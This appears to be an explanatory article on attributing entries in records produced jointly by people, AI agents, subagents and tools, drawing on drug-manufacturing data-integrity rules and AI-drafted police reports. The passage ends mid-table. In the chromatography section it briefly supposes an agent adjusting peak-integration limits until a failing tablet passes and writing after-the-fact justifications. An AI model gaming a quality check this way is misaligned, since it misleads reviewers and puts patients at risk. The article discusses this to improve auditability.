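# Attributing each entry in records written by people, AI agents, subagents and tools

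## What it means to attribute an entry in a mixed record

Attributing an entry in a record means establishing who or what produced it, and when. People have long done this with signatures and initials. A laboratory analyst who weighs a sample writes down the weight, the date and their initials, so anyone who later doubts the weight knows whom to ask. This works if the person who signs the entry also did the work, which is less safe to assume when people share a task with artificial intelligence (AI). One person may ask a question, an AI agent may pass part of it to a second agent, an ordinary program may fetch a number from a database, and another program may tidy the document that includes the number.

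A *mixed record* contains entries from different kinds of producer, such as people, AI agents, subagents and tools. An *entry* is the smallest part of the record that a reviewer attributes on its own, such as a message, a changed line, a logged action or a stated claim. The *producer* is the person or software that generated the entry's content. Reviewers often turn to a mixed record after something has gone wrong, to find out where the mistake began, who asked for the work, whether anybody checked it and who now has to explain it. Document editing software commonly gives them a single field for all of this, such as "author" or "last edited by".

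### Models, agents and the software around them

The AI *models* discussed here are programs that take in text and generate more text. Developers train them on very large bodies of writing instead of spelling out rules for their behaviour. On its own, a model cannot open a file or query a database, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the company's Claude model has no access to the earlier turns of a conversation. A surrounding program has to resend those turns with each call, together with the instructions and a description of every available tool.

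That surrounding program is the *harness*. It sends the model its prompts, runs tools when the model's output calls for them, returns the results to the model and keeps the log. A *tool* is ordinary software that the harness runs, such as a database query or a file editor. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which the harness passes in a tool's name and some input and gets back a string of text. That design doesn't require the text to include a unit, a date or a source.

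An *agent* is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that its output can lead to actions whose results can shape its next output. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle of user input, model reasoning, tool calls and tool results in the company's coding agent, Codex.

An agent can start another agent, called a *subagent*, to do part of a task. In Anthropic's coding product, each subagent has its own instructions, permissions and context window (the text the model can take into account at one time). This keeps the main conversation short, because a subagent can read dozens of files and, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, "only its final message returns to the parent". The parent agent therefore receives a conclusion without the material behind it, which is a problem if the conclusion is wrong.

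The last term, *configuration*, means whatever determined an agent's behaviour at a given moment, including the model version, prompts, harness version, tools and settings. The model's name covers only part of this. On BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web, Anthropic measured 45.3% accuracy for its Opus 4.6 model in one set-up, and 61.6% when the model could filter its tools' output before reading it. The harness's name is not enough by itself either. Anthropic's engineers found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, and that Opus 4.5 did not do so in the same harness. Both findings come from a company reporting on its own products, but they support the modest point that a log identifying an agent by one name leaves out things that change what the agent does.

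### An example record

Take an imaginary company in which an analyst uses an agent to prepare a report on shipments. The record has eight entries.

| Entry | What happens | Producer |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The analyst asks an agent how many parts a warehouse shipped in May. | Analyst |
| E2 | The agent hands the question to a subagent. | Agent |
| E3 | A query tool returns 1,240, counted in boxes of ten. | Query tool |
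| E4 | The subagent reports "1,240 parts". | Subagent |
| E5 | The agent puts "1,240 parts" in its report. | Agent |
| E6 | The analyst changes this to "about 1,200 parts". | Analyst |
| E7 | A formatting tool rewrites the file. | Formatting tool |
| E8 | The manager approves the report. | Manager |

The warehouse shipped 12,400 parts, so the approved report is wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose somebody notices in July and opens the file to find out why. The "last edited by" field correctly lists the formatting tool, but that tool only adjusted spacing and line breaks. The approval correctly lists the manager, who accepted the report four entries after the mistake was made and had no reason to look at the database.

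The analyst typed the words "about 1,200 parts" in the entry before the formatting tool's, but only rounded a figure that the agent had copied from the subagent. Naming the analyst as the source is the most tempting mistake in this record, because the analyst is a person and the words match. The word "parts" first appears next to the number at E4. At E3 the number is still correct, as a count of boxes.

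The error therefore arose between E3 and E4, when a count of boxes became a count of parts. The subagent may not deserve all the blame, because the tool returned a number without a unit. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on drug manufacturing records, gives nearly the same example as a warning, saying that the number "23" is meaningless without further information such as the unit "mg". A tool that returned "1,240 boxes of ten parts" might have prevented the mistake. If the harness passed on only the subagent's final message, the agent that wrote E5 never had E3 in its context and was poorly placed to catch the mistake.

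### What "attributable" means

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from drug regulation. In the early 1990s Stan Woollen, then an official at the FDA, coined the acronym ALCOA for the qualities that make data fit for regulators to use: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Woollen (2010), in *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA*, traces these qualities to older FDA rules, above all those for laboratory studies. In his account, attributable data can be traced to the individual who observed and recorded them and also to their source, such as the study or the analytical run. Regulators later added complete, consistent, enduring and available, and called the longer list "ALCOA+". The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, says in its *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) that the longer list changes the emphasis but not the expectations, and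 asks that data be "attributable to the person generating the data". The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, or PIC/S, through which national medicines inspectorates work together, uses wider wording. PIC/S (2021) says a reader should be able to tell which "individual or computerised system" carried out a task, and when.

If an entry must be attributed to a "person", E3 and E4 have no obvious answer, because no person generated either. PIC/S's wider wording, "individual or computerised system", fits both. Earlier guidance from the World Health Organization, WHO (2016), had already allowed the originator of data to be "a person or computer system". MHRA uses the narrower wording but allows for machines elsewhere in its guidance, where it has automatically generated data point to "the original data source", which for E3 is the warehouse database. These rules therefore already cover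 software that produces data, although their drafters had instruments and laboratory systems in mind more than agents that write sentences.

The same guidance also covers records written by someone other than the person who did the work. A worker in a sterile area may be unable to stop and write without endangering the product, so a second person, the scribe, takes the notes. MHRA wants the record to identify both people, the scribe to write during the work, and the worker to countersign where possible. An agent that reports a subagent's result is a little like a scribe. The important difference is that a scribe watches the task, while the agent in E5 had only the subagent's account of it.

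### The questions inside "who did this?"

Regulators describe a good log of changes by what a reader can reconstruct from it, which in WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* (2021) is the "who, what, when and why" of an action. At a laboratory bench, one name usually answers "who", because the person who weighed the sample usually also chose how to do it and wrote down the result. In a mixed record, "who" covers a producer, a configuration, an instructing person, an approver and an answerable person. E4, the entry in which the subagent reports "1,240 parts", shows how much these can differ.

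The subagent produced E4. A log that labelled all machine-written text "AI" would not show this, so it would not distinguish the entry where the mistake arose from E5, which repeated it.

Knowing who or what produced an entry does not establish how that producer was configured at the time. A person keeps the same name and memory from May to July, but an agent may keep its name while its developer replaces the model or somebody rewrites the prompt. The subagent that produced E4 has its own configuration, which may differ from the agent's. The text of E4 would be the same whether or not the subagent's instructions included the sentence "shipments are stored in boxes of ten". If they did, the subagent failed to use information it had, and a different model might do better. If they didn't, it filled a gap with the most likely word, and the easy remedy is to add the sentence.

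The *instructing person* is the person whose request and authority an agent or tool acted on. For E4 this is the analyst, who asked the question in E1. The subagent's immediate instructions came from the agent, though, which may have reworded the question. If E2 asked for "shipment volume" where the analyst had asked for parts, the analyst is still the instructing person but is hardly the source of the confusion. A reviewer therefore needs the wording of both E1 and E2. The formatting tool in E7 may run automatically every time someone saves a file, in which case its instructing person is whoever set it up that way, perhaps years ago.

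The *approver* of an entry is the person who reviewed and accepted it. Nobody approved E4. The manager approved a file containing a rounded version of the figure in E4, and probably didn't know E4 existed. How far others can rely on an approval depends on its stated meaning. By approving the report, the manager may have meant "I checked these figures" or only "this can go out". European drug regulators are moving to make such meanings explicit. The draft revision of the documentation rules in PIC/S's *Chapter 4* lists review, approval, responsibility and authorship as different things a signature can mean.

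The *answerable person* must explain an entry and bear the consequences if it is wrong. A subagent cannot usefully do either, so a person, or an organisation that appoints one, must answer for E4. That person could be the analyst, the manager or the head of the department. Inspecting the log cannot show which, because answerability comes from a rule the company adopts beforehand, not from what happened during the work. The same PIC/S draft contains such a rule, which leaves the regulated company accountable for the integrity of records made with AI.

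E4 needs its own recorded time, separate from the date on the finished file. That time shows which configuration was in force and places the subagent's report after the query and before the agent's draft. Order also matters for approval. If the formatting tool had run after the manager approved the file, the file on disk would have differed from the approved one, and a reviewer would have had to show that the difference was harmless. When several machines write to one record, their clocks have to agree for these times to be comparable, which is why MHRA asks for synchronised clocks and a stated time zone even in ordinary laboratories.

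Making the manager answerable settles who must explain the error, but the explanation itself has to come from the other answers. The June report will go through the same query tool and the same subagent, and reprimanding the manager or reminding the analyst to be careful when rounding would not fix the missing unit. For a one-off report, it may well be enough for the manager to apologise and correct the figure, and MHRA wants the effort spent on data integrity to be in proportion to the risk.

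### Changes and claims

A *change* is an event that alters text. A *claim* is something stated as true in an entry, and it can pass through many entries, either word for word or reworded. In the example, E4 contains a claim but doesn't change the report, which does not exist yet. E5 adds text to the report and repeats E4's claim. E6 changes the wording and makes an exact claim approximate. E7 changes the file without adding a new claim.

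A document's change history can show that the analyst replaced one phrase with another and that the formatting tool then rewrote the file. But the reader of a wrong report usually wants to know where a claim was first made and on what basis. Here, the claim was first made in E4, based on E3. Even a perfect history of the file would begin at E5, so it would include neither entry. Searching the earlier entries for the figure does not help much, because the analyst rounded "1,240" to "1,200", which does not appear before E6. A reviewer can trace the claim back to E4 only if each entry is linked to the one it drew on.

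Copying also makes a claim look better supported than it is. By the time the manager reads the report, the same number has appeared in the subagent's message, the agent's draft and the analyst's revision. Someone who found all three might take them for agreement among a subagent, an agent and a person, although they all come from one query.

Drug inspectors face a similar problem with summary reports, which factories and their customers send each other in place of full data. PIC/S warns that these summaries often leave out critical supporting data, so the recipient cannot review the original, and tells companies and inspectors not to rely on summaries alone. It also expects authorised staff at the original site to review a summary before it is sent, and a signed declaration of accuracy to accompany it. E4 is such a summary, but it had no reviewer at the original site and has no declaration.

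A single phrase can have more than one origin, too. In "about 1,200 parts", the query tool supplied the quantity, the analyst rounded it, and the subagent supplied the word "parts". The quantity and the rounding are defensible, but "parts" is a mistake. An ordinary edit history would attribute the whole phrase, including the subagent's mistake, to the analyst.

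## Drug manufacturing and laboratory records

Drug inspectors depend on records because they cannot judge a tablet's strength by looking at it. An inspector may visit long after a batch has gone on sale, and has to work out from the files whether the laboratory did its tests and reported them honestly. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if its manufacturer breaks the rules of current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), even when nothing is wrong with the drug itself. A drug can therefore count as adulterated because the laboratory cannot show who did a test, even if the result was right.

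### What audit trails and signatures must show

The FDA set its requirements for computerised records in Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). Companies must use "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that record when operators create, modify or delete a record. An audit trail is a log that the system generates automatically, so an analyst cannot choose what goes into it. Changes must leave earlier values readable, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. When a commenter on the proposed rule asked whether systems should be able to detect missing records, the FDA replied in the Federal Register (1997) that the audit trail would cover deletions.

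A signature under Part 11 must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". The company must link each signature to its record so that nobody can easily copy it to another record. Only one person may ever use each signature, and the company must verify that person's identity before assigning it.

The FDA's definition of a handwritten signature uses "individual" because, as the agency explained in the Federal Register, "person" in the underlying statute also covers companies and partnerships. The definition of an electronic signature uses "individual" too. The drafters wanted to exclude firms and presumably gave no thought to software, but the wording excludes both. They did consider people who sign for someone else, who sign their own name and add a note that they are acting for the other person.

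The FDA enforces Part 11 less strictly than it is written. In 2003 guidance, the agency said it did not intend to enforce Part 11's own requirements for audit trails and validation (testing that a system does what its users need) while it re-examined the rule. Drug makers still had to meet the older manufacturing rules, which require complete laboratory data and a record of who performed and checked each test. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity, which it still lists as final, is based mainly on those older rules.

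According to that FDA guidance, a system does not conform to the manufacturing rules if two analysts both log in as "lab1", because the login doesn't show which of them changed a result. A shared account is acceptable for viewing data if it cannot change anything, but not for reviewing data, because a review must be attributed to a named person. The FDA also recommends that system administrators, who can alter files and settings, be independent of the people responsible for the content.

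### A chromatography result

Long before AI agents, laboratories kept records in which people and software both produced entries. One example is high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), a common way to measure how much of a drug a tablet contains. A pump pushes the dissolved sample through a packed tube, the sample's components come out at different times, and a detector plots each one as a peak. The area under the peak is proportional to the amount of the substance. To calculate the area, which chemists call integrating the peak, the software sets where the peak starts and ends and draws a baseline beneath it. It then compares the area with that of a standard, a solution of known strength.

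Integration leaves room for both judgement and cheating. The FDA explains that a user can make a peak appear smaller or larger by changing the baseline and reprocessing the data.

Suppose a tablet passes if it contains 95% to 105% of the labelled dose, and the standard, which represents 100%, has a peak area of 50,000 units. This example uses invented figures to illustrate an ordinary procedure.

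| Step | What happens | What the system logs |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The instrument acquires the signal. | Raw data file, instrument, sample, time, and the analyst who started the run |
| C2 | Version 7 of the laboratory's method integrates the peak and gets an area of 47,200, or 94.4%. | Method version, integration settings, time and result |
| C3 | The analyst moves the end of the peak by hand and gets 48,100, or 96.2%. | Analyst, time, old and new settings, old and new results, and the reason: "method cut off the tail of the peak" |
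| C4 | A second person reviews the result and signs it. | Reviewer's name, time, and the meaning "approval" |

The FDA's example of an HPLC audit trail includes the user name, the date and time of the run, the integration settings and the details of any reprocessing, with a justification. The agency wants the system to save the data after each step rather than only at the end of a series of samples. It also requires laboratories to keep every result, so the failing result of 94.4% has to stay in the record with the passing 96.2%.

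A reviewer can tell from C1 which instrument produced the signal and who started the run. C2 has no human author in the usual sense, because nobody decided where this particular peak should end. The people who wrote and approved version 7 decided how peaks should end for all samples. This causes little trouble because the method is fixed, so the version number is enough to identify what the software did and why. A reviewer who doubts the 94.4% can rerun version 7 on the stored raw data and should get the same result.

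C3 needs more care because the analyst changed a failing result to a passing one. The log shows who made the change, when, and the reason they gave, but not whether the reason was good. To judge that, the reviewer has to open the trace and check whether version 7 cut off the tail. A printout may not be enough, which is why the FDA distinguishes fixed records from "dynamic" ones that a user can reprocess, and expects laboratories to preserve the dynamic form.

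The reviewer should also check the standard. If version 7 cut off the tail of the standard's peak as well, and the analyst corrected only the sample, the comparison now overstates the sample's drug content. Correcting both might raise the standard's area to 51,000, and the tablet's result would then be 94.3% of the dose, which still fails. Every field in the entry for C3 would be accurate, so a reviewer could find the error only by tracing the entry back to the data it drew on.

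The signature at C4 is only as reliable as the review behind it. The FDA compares reading an audit trail to checking the cross-outs on a paper record, and expects whoever reviews a result to review its trail of changes too. In Europe, the 2025 draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the manufacturing guide's annex on computerised systems, goes somewhat further. Under the draft, someone not directly involved in the work should review the trail, normally before the company releases the batch. If the system lets someone change a signed record, the changed record should clearly appear as unsigned.

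### An AI agent in place of the automatic step

Suppose the laboratory replaces version 7 with an agent built on a large language model. The agent receives the trace, sets the start and end of the peak through the chromatography software, and writes a reason. It returns 96.2% straight away, and the analyst has nothing to correct.

Much of the existing system still works. The raw data file is the same, and if the chromatography software logs the limits that the agent set, a reviewer can recalculate the area from them and check against the trace whether they are sensible. The requirement to keep every result becomes more useful, because an agent can try twenty sets of limits in the time an analyst needs for one. The FDA uses the phrase "testing into compliance" for testing different samples until one passes, and an agent that adjusted the limits until the tablet passed would be doing much the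 same with the calculation. This could happen without dishonest intent, for instance if somebody had included the 95% passing limit in the agent's prompt as background. A reviewer could not detect it from a log that kept only the final attempt.

The FDA's approach to validation also carries over to AI models. The FDA warns that a company that validates a computer system, but not for its intended use, cannot know whether its workflow runs correctly. Similarly, a vendor's evidence that a model reads charts well would not show that it can integrate a particular drug's peaks on a particular laboratory's instruments.

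Signatures are harder to adapt. Part 11 defines an electronic signature as one that an individual executes, adopts or authorises, so the agent can produce C2 but cannot sign it. A person has to sign, and the meaning they give the signature matters. An analyst who signed as the author of the integration would be claiming a decision that the agent made, so "review" or "responsibility" would be more accurate. The FDA's old rule for people who sign for others suggests that the entry should identify the agent as itself and note the analyst for whom it acted. Letting the agent sign with the analyst's password would break the requirement that only a signature's genuine owner uses it.

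Part 11 is more helpful on who is accountable. It requires written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions "initiated under their electronic signatures", and an analyst can initiate an agent's work just as they can an instrument's. The FDA added in the Federal Register that ultimate responsibility for complying with Part 11 generally rests with the people responsible for a record's content. A company can apply both principles to an agent without any change in the law.

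The second difficulty is recording the agent's configuration. "Version 7" fully described the old step, but the model's version number leaves out the agent's prompt, which a supervisor might rewrite. Even with the same model and prompt, a language model may produce different output on the same input, so a reviewer can repeat the calculation but may not get the same limits by running the agent again. Storing the prompt, model version and tool settings with the entry only partly solves this, but it lets a reviewer check whether results differ after the prompt changes.

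It is unclear whether drug makers would have to do this. The draft *Annex 11* would require a controlled procedure for any change to a system's configuration. Its glossary defines configuration as an arrangement of functional units relating to the choice of hardware, software and documentation. A prompt might count as software, documentation or neither. A cautious laboratory would treat the prompt as part of the method and put it through the same approval as version 7.

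The agent's written reason is also weaker evidence than the analyst's. A supervisor can ask the analyst what they saw in the trace, and can discipline them for lying about it. The agent's reason is generated text, which may fit the new limits without describing what led to them. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, lists such after-the-fact rationales among the features of language models that fit badly with European validation demands. The reason can still help a reviewer, who can check it against the trace.

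Shared accounts also make agents' entries hard to attribute. Suppose the laboratory runs three agents, one to integrate peaks, one to check sample names and one to draft reports, and all three connect to the chromatography software through a system account called "AI_SERVICE". The audit trail will record that AI_SERVICE changed the limits, but a reviewer will not know which agent did it, on whose instruction, or with what prompt. The shared "lab1" login causes the same problem, but in that case the laboratory can ask the people who used it.

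Separate accounts for each agent would help, though they fit the rules awkwardly. The FDA wants actions attributable to "a specific individual", and the draft *Annex 11* would require "unique and personal accounts" for all users and treat shared accounts that can change data as a violation. The 2011 version does not mention these points, according to *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, a comparison by the consultancy ProPharma. An agent's account can be unique but hardly personal. The FDA's guidance offers a better model. Its list of the information that should accompany a data value includes both the user ID of the person who ran the test and the ID of the instrument that acquired the data. An agent's identifier could be recorded alongside the person's in the same way, without replacing it.

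The agent's actions might also never reach the audit trail. Part 11 refers to "operator entries and actions", and the draft *Annex 11* would have systems log "all manual user interactions". An agent that sets the limits through a programming interface does nothing manually, so a software supplier reading the draft clause literally might leave its actions out. But the draft's glossary defines an audit trail by the events that create, modify or delete a record, whatever caused them. Replacing "manual user interactions" with wording closer to that definition would remove the doubt.

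Even with a complete log, reviewers can miss errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of deviations (departures from the expected process). Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared the ratings by site, they found that one site's deviations had always been rated low or medium, though some should have been high risk. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the model gave low scores to reports without words such as "sterile".

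This is one consultant's account of one unnamed client, but the mechanism is plausible. Every entry had a known producer and a named approver, and the approvals were sincere. The model was used on a kind of site that was new to it, and the fault became visible only when somebody sorted several months of entries by site. To find a similar fault in the chromatography example, a reviewer would need to sort results by prompt or model version, which is possible only if the laboratory stored that information with each result.

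### How regulators have responded

European regulators have proposed to keep language models out of this kind of work. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S opened a consultation on revisions to Annex 11 and the chapter on documentation, and on a new annex about AI, *Annex 22*. The new annex concerns models in critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would permit only models that are both static, meaning they do not go on learning during use, and deterministic, meaning they give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used" in critical applications. This would cover the agent in the chromatography example, since its output decides whether a batch of tablets passes.

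Determinism helps with attribution, although the draft does not present it that way. A small neural network trained to integrate peaks and then frozen would behave like version 7. A reviewer could identify it by its version number and run it again. The draft would also require change control, configuration control and measures to detect unauthorised changes, so that the version number stays reliable. It has no clause on what information should accompany each output in the record, but there is less need for one when models are frozen and deterministic.

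For less critical work, the draft would allow language models if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose. If a permitted model only advises a human operator, and the company has therefore tested it less thoroughly, the company would have to describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's performance "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. Bhandari calls this a trade, with less testing of the model in return for more monitoring of the person, and thinks the monitoring is harder because most teams have little practice in showing that a person reviews consistently.

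The exclusion of language models may not last. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the responses suggested support for allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). The EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a trade report on the event, describes the agency as reassessing its position. Drapeau argues that lifting the ban would change little, because language models would still have difficulty meeting other requirements in the draft. For example, a company must show that its test data played no part in training the model, which is close to impossible if it rents the model and has never seen the training data.

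The timetable has also slipped. The European inspectors' work plan, as listed by GMP Publishing, had both annexes due in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the publication date for Annex 22. In early November 2026 it was still a consultation draft, so manufacturers cannot yet rely on its wording to justify a practice or rule one out.

The FDA has no equivalent annex but has applied its existing rules to a company that used AI agents. In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, and in April 2026 the agency sent it a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records, the instructions for making each product. It had also distributed drugs without first validating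 its manufacturing process. When investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

The FDA did not accept this excuse. It found that nobody had properly reviewed the documents, which broke a rule that makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. The agency did not treat the use of AI as a violation in itself, and an attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) likewise did not read the letter as a sign that it opposes AI.

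Purolea is an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to how careful manufacturers use agents. Investigators also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). It appears to be the first to cite the misuse of AI as a manufacturing deficiency in its own right, according to Manufacturing Chemist, another trade publication.

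According to its letter, the FDA learned from the company's own statements to investigators that agents had written the documents. The letter mentions nothing in the files themselves that showed this. Purolea has stopped production. If it resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear whatever an agent produces. The FDA did not ask the company to mark which documents an agent had written, so an inspector returning to Livonia could find a procedure that a named person had reviewed and signed, with nothing in it to show that an agent had drafted the text.

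## Police reports drafted by AI

Who chose the words in a police report can matter in court, where a defence lawyer may question an officer about a single sentence. The California Public Defenders Association told legislators that prosecutors usually file cases based on police reports, without doing their own investigation.

Since 2024, some American police departments have used language models to write first drafts of reports. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, which sells Tasers and is the largest supplier of body cameras to US police. Draft One writes a narrative from the audio of an officer's body camera, and the officer edits and signs it.

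### From recording to signed report

An Axon manager told Police Magazine that Draft One's software first transcribes the recording, and a language model then turns the transcript into a narrative, following a set of instructions. The model receives no video, so Axon encourages officers to describe aloud what they see. The table is based on Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (18 May 2026) and lists what the company's software keeps unless a department changes the settings.

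| Step | What happens | What the software keeps |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | The camera records and software transcribes the sound. | Recording and transcript |
| D2 | The officer selects recordings and enters the incident type, the charge level and whether anyone was arrested. | The officer's name, the recordings used and the details entered |
| D3 | The officer can type or dictate further details. | Whether the officer gave details, but not their content |
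| D4 | The language model writes a draft. | The fact of the request, but not the draft |
| D5 | The officer edits the draft. | No history of the edits |
| D6 | The officer types their name under a statement. | The signing and the full text of the statement |
| D7 | The officer submits the report, or pastes the text into another company's records system. | The submitted report, if the department uses Axon's records system |

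The officer is the instructing person at D2 and the approver at D6, and will normally be the answerable person if the report is wrong. The language model is the producer of the draft. By default, Draft One writes in the first person, as if the officer were speaking, which hides the model's role.

Axon gives departments several ways to make officers read what they sign. Draft One puts bracketed instructions where the recording lacked information, and the officer has to fill them in or delete them before submitting. A department can also have it insert absurd sentences, such as ones about trained squirrels, which the officer must find and delete. Another setting requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement without checking any facts.

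These checks may catch an officer who doesn't read the draft carefully, but they don't record the corrections an officer makes. *AI Witness* (Kelley, 2025) describes a demonstration in which an officer in Arvada, Colorado, took a report of a stolen vehicle from a colleague playing the victim. The colleague spelled out the surname "Martines" and mentioned a vape pen, but the draft had "Martinez" and a "bank pen". The officer caught both mistakes. If the officer had missed them, a reader of the final report would probably have blamed the officer's hearing or typing.

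The default statement at D6 has the officer confirm that they reviewed the report and that it matches their recollection. The officer signs this statement before the text leaves Axon's software. Police in Aurora, Colorado, told Kelley that officers typically paste the draft into a Word document, revise it there and then transfer it to the records system. The signature therefore doesn't cover any corrections made in Word.

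### What EFF found

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and public records from dozens of police agencies. At the time, Draft One saved neither its first draft nor the officer's revisions. If an officer pasted the text into another company's system, the draft was lost when the officer closed the browser tab, and only the officer could tell, from memory, which words were theirs and which were the software's.

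Axon had audit logs, but for Draft One they showed little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the disclosure. EFF found no way for a department to export a list of all Draft One reports or of the officers who used the tool, so an auditor would have had to open the logs one officer or one report at a time.

The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025. Its staff could search for the words "draft one" because its reports included a sentence disclosing the use of AI. The true number may be higher, since officers can delete an automatic header or footer before they copy the text, according to Axon's 2026 guide.

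Axon had better information about the use of Draft One than some of its customers. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports, an Axon representative said the software had no filter for them. Axon tracked the use of Draft One internally, so it exported the data itself and later gave the department code to export it.

That gap has since narrowed. Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers a whole department. But for departments that use another company's records system, the logged fields are the officer, their network address and the recordings. A reviewer would have to use the recordings to work out which police report each draft became.

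### Axon's case for keeping only the final report

An Axon product manager, in a discussion that EFF quotes, said the absence of stored drafts was "by design". The company wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors and did not want extra copies in circulation. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. On this view, the department keeps only the report the officer approved, as it always has, and the officer answers for all of it. Boulder's spokesperson likewise told Kelley that every report remains entirely the responsibility of the officer who writes it.

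It is reasonable to require officers to explain any false statement they sign, whatever software they used. But the comparison with a word processor fails because the officer is not the only one producing the words. EFF objects that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of Axon and the officer. Axon's sales material makes a closer comparison, to officers who dictate reports by telephone and then sign them. Someone else types those reports, but the officer chooses what to say, whereas Draft One composes its account from everything the microphone picked up, including what other people said.

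EFF warned in its December 2025 review that an officer whose testimony contradicts their report could claim that the AI wrote the contradictory part. Without the AI's draft, nobody could show that the officer was lying, and an honest officer could not prove that the mistake came from the software.

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses police narratives written with AI. Kelley reports that the office objects partly because Draft One keeps no record of what it produced or what the officer fixed, and partly because some errors are small enough for a reviewer to miss. If drafts were stored, a department could look for patterns across hundreds of reports, much as the drug company's consultant did by sorting risk ratings by site.

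Axon's *FAQ* (2025), written in June for police agencies that share data with the company, describes a project in which a language model compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises the officers' edits. Axon wanted to use the summaries to improve its product and planned to remove personal information from them. The summaries would be of little use to a court asking about a particular sentence in a report.

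### California's law

California changed the rules with Senate Bill 524, which became Chapter 587 of the Statutes of 2025 on 10 October and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 524*, a copy of the final text, has four requirements that bear on attribution:

- **Disclosure.** The report must name every AI program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
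- **Signature.** The officer who prepared the report must sign to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.
- **First draft.** The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines this as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence".
- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a log identifying the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used.

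The disclosure covers the whole report, like the labels that some programmers put on code changes, and is the same whether the software wrote one paragraph or all of them. The signature has a fixed meaning, as signatures do in drug laboratories, and applies to the final version. This closes the gap that Aurora's practice would leave. The signature also covers more than Axon's default statement, which refers only to the officer's recollection.

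Under the same law, no draft counts as the officer's statement, so a lawyer presumably could not present the first draft as something the officer said and later changed. The draft remains available as evidence of what the software produced.

As amended on 26 March 2025, an earlier version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required agencies to keep every draft, and the drafting program to keep all changes that the person preparing the report made to the AI's text. Its audit trail would also have named anyone who changed the report. The Senate Rules Committee's September analysis, *SB 524* (2025), attributes the narrower audit trail to amendments in the Assembly. One law firm's notice to clients, LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, presents the dropped requirements as the law.

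The Peace Officers Research Association of California opposed the bill. According to the Assembly analysis *SB 524* (California Legislature, 2025), the association objected to the cost of keeping all drafts and an audit trail. It also feared that lawyers would use the disclosure to discredit officers, and that officers might unknowingly break the law by using a spell-checker. The final text largely addresses the spell-checker concern, because it covers only systems that write narratives from footage or an officer's dictation. The cost also looks modest, since the Assembly's appropriations committee thought the law might cost more than $150,000 across about 600 agencies, though that estimate was for the narrower version of the bill.

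Supporters of the bill told legislators that the products already had the necessary features. EFF disagreed. In response to the signing, it pointed out that Draft One kept no first draft, so departments would have to save the drafts themselves, stop using the product or get Axon to change it.

Citing new legislation, Axon scheduled the December 2025 release of a new feature that saves original drafts. The May 2026 guide explains how to use it. The feature is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies. If a department turns it on, the software saves the draft as it was before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing, but not the edited versions.

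A department that turns the feature on can still lose drafts. One setting deletes drafts along with the recordings they came from, so Axon warns departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than recordings. In Axon's own records system, sealing part of an incident by redacting the narrative deletes the whole original draft unless somebody has downloaded it first.

### Comparing a first draft with the final report

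California's rule lets a reader compare the first draft with the signed report. In an invented example, an officer goes to a shop where a clerk has accused a customer of hiding a bottle under their coat. The officer uses Draft One to write the report, and the department saves the first draft.

| Line | First draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The clerk told me that the customer hid a bottle under their coat. | The same |
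| R2 | The customer admitted taking the bottle. | The same |
| R3 | The customer appeared drunk. | The same |
| R4 | [INSERT description of the customer's behaviour] | The customer tried to push past me. |
| R5 | The bottle cost $15. | The bottle cost $50. |

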